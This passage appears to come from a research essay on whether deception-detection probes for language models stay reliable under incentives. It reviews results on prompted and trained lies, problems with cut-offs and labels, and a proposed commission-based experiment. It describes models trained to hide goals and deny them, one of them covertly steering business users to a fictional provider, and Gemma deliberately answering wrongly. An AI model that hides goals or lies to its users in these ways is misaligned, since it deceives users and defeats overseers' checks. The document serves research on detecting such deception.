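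| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The two insider-trading results differ considerably even though the scenarios are closely related, so a probe can lose much of its accuracy without a change of motive.

### A lost signal or a misplaced cut-off

Cooney and colleagues' Varied Deception test has 64 prompts that lead models to lie about trivia for a wide range of reasons, including pressure, role-play and direct instruction. Half of the prompts tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors did better on more capable models. The overall scores pool the different reasons, so we can't tell from them whether lies told under heavy pressure were harder to catch than lies told on request.

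The researchers then trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. The detectors were much less accurate on these denials:

| Detector | Accuracy on prompted lies | Accuracy on trained lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 85% | 52% | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 81% | 65% | 0.75 |
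| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.62 |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest. The second model scored 82% on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which made detection easier.

Goldowsky-Dill's probe was barely more accurate than guessing, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a well-placed cut-off would make it about 68% accurate. Much of the failure therefore came from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary requests that involved no lying.

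A strong incentive could cause the same problem. Suppose honest answers have an average score of 0 and lies an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 1 gives an accuracy of 84%. Now suppose a threat raises both sets of scores by 1. The detector then catches 98% of the lies but clears only 50% of the honest answers, so its accuracy falls to 74%. The AUROC stays at 0.92. As with suspicious human judges, a researcher who tested the detector only on lies would mistake the shift for better detection.

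Cooney and colleagues also checked whether training or the subject of the lie had caused the drop. They used prompts instead of training to make a model hide what it knew about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe got 85% on these prompted lies, so training seems to have caused its drop. Goldowsky-Dill's probe was at chance even on the prompted lies, so it couldn't detect this kind of secret even without the training. A drop in performance between ordered lies and trained ones can therefore have different causes for different detectors.

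Larger probes with more training data have since done much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could recognise from the transcript alone. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues' work, so the earlier failure wasn't inevitable.

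But a simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting the lie. If a model's inclination to confess is this informative, the result may not carry over to a model with a strong reason to keep denying the lie.

One of the eight models steered business users towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business users and only 2% of similar denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to a free user. An incentive is also part of the context, so it too could change what the model takes to be true.

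### Whether the labelled lies are lies

Smith and colleagues think that uncertainty about why a model gives a false answer undermines many tests of deception detectors. The answer might be strategic, but it might also be a reflex from training, role-play, or a sincere statement of a belief that the prompt has changed. They tried one MASK prompt on Gemini 2.5 Pro, casting it as a guard who had to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini described the guard snapping to attention with his heart racing, and wrote the lie as dialogue. It seemed to be writing a story, so it may not have intended to deceive anyone.

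When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a single message telling it to stop role-playing was almost always enough to get it to drop the false claim. A benchmark might count both false claims as lies, although Gemini may have believed the first.

Sometimes a model gives a false answer without hiding that it is false. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses and said the right answer would help build a biological weapon. The model gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had deliberately tried to disrupt the plan. Smith and colleagues suspect that it was trying to refuse while obeying an instruction to reply with one letter. They used an early version of a *Liars' Bench* setting that the benchmark's creators have since revised.

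Cooney and colleagues checked a later version of that setting for Llama 3.3 70B. Their reviewing model's judgments differed from the answer key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If a third of the "lies" were sincere answers, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.83. The best probe that Moustafa and colleagues trained within this setting scored 0.82, though on a different model, so it may be close to the limit that the labels allow.

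Labelling errors would mislead a study of incentives most if they grew with the incentive. If an implausible threat pushed the model into role-play, a probe's score might fall as the threat grew because fewer of the statements labelled as lies would be actual lies.

### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies varies the strength of an incentive while holding the lie fixed, and no other published test that does so has been found. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* comes close by comparing answers to the same questions with and without an incentive. Adding the incentive consistently raised a score for leaning towards fabricated answers but hardly changed a score for deceptive behaviour. However, the study used only one strength of incentive and did not test a lie detector.

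Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to the right controls. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. They ran each hinted prompt up to 16 times, until they had one answer that followed the hint and one that didn't, so both answers came under the same pressure. In models from Qwen3.5 9B upwards, their largest probe separated the two almost perfectly. However, a hint from an answer key may persuade a model that it was wrong, and this test too had only one level of pressure.

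A better experiment would extend this design. Suppose a model acts as a sales agent whose notes say that a laptop's battery lasts eight hours, and a customer will buy the laptop only if told that it lasts twelve. The prompt offers a commission of $1, $100 or $10,000 and is otherwise identical. The researchers would first ask about the battery neutrally to check that the model had understood the notes. They would also check that it lied more often as the commission rose, because otherwise the three amounts wouldn't be different incentives for that model.

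The detector should judge the same false answer at each commission level. A larger commission will also produce lies in new scenarios, so researchers could compare only the scenarios that produce the same lie at every level. They could also insert the answer "twelve hours" themselves. This would give them more data, but a model's activity may be different when it didn't choose the answer, so it would be worth using both methods.

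The model should give its honest answers under the same incentive. Some would come from the same prompts, when the model told the truth and gave up its commission. Others would come from a reversed version in which the customer will buy only if the battery lasts eight hours, so telling the truth earns the commission. Without the reversed version, a probe that reacts to disobedience could be mistaken for a lie detector, or a probe could fail for reasons unrelated to lying.

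The researchers would train each detector on ordered lies, set its cut-off at the lowest commission and leave it unchanged. They would report its AUROC and accuracy separately for each level, then train a new probe at each level and test it on scenarios it hadn't seen. The combination of results would help to explain any change:

| AUROC of the unchanged probe | Accuracy at the old cut-off | AUROC of the retrained probe | Likely explanation |
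|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | The incentive doesn't affect the signal |
| Steady | Falls | Steady | The incentive shifts the scores of lies and truths alike |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Motivated lies leave a different trace |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Motivated lies leave a weaker trace |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Motivated lies leave a stronger trace, as leakage would predict |

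A fixed answer can't test the verbal half of the hypothesis, because the words "twelve hours" are the same whatever the commission. Testing it would require the model to write a full reply in its own words, with only the false claim held constant. A second model would then judge the replies without being shown the commission, because a mention of the $10,000 might make it more likely to rate any agent as dishonest, including the honest ones.

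The experiment would be much cheaper than the human equivalent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, researchers would need about

2.8² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680 answers per level

A model can produce 680 replies about one laptop in minutes, but they would reveal little about other lies. The replies would have to come from hundreds of different scenarios, with several kinds of incentive, such as a bonus for the company or a threat to replace the model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* warns that estimates become unstable when a model tells few lies. The model would probably lie least often at the lowest commission, so the researchers might have to run thousands of scenarios at that level to collect enough lies for a fair comparison.
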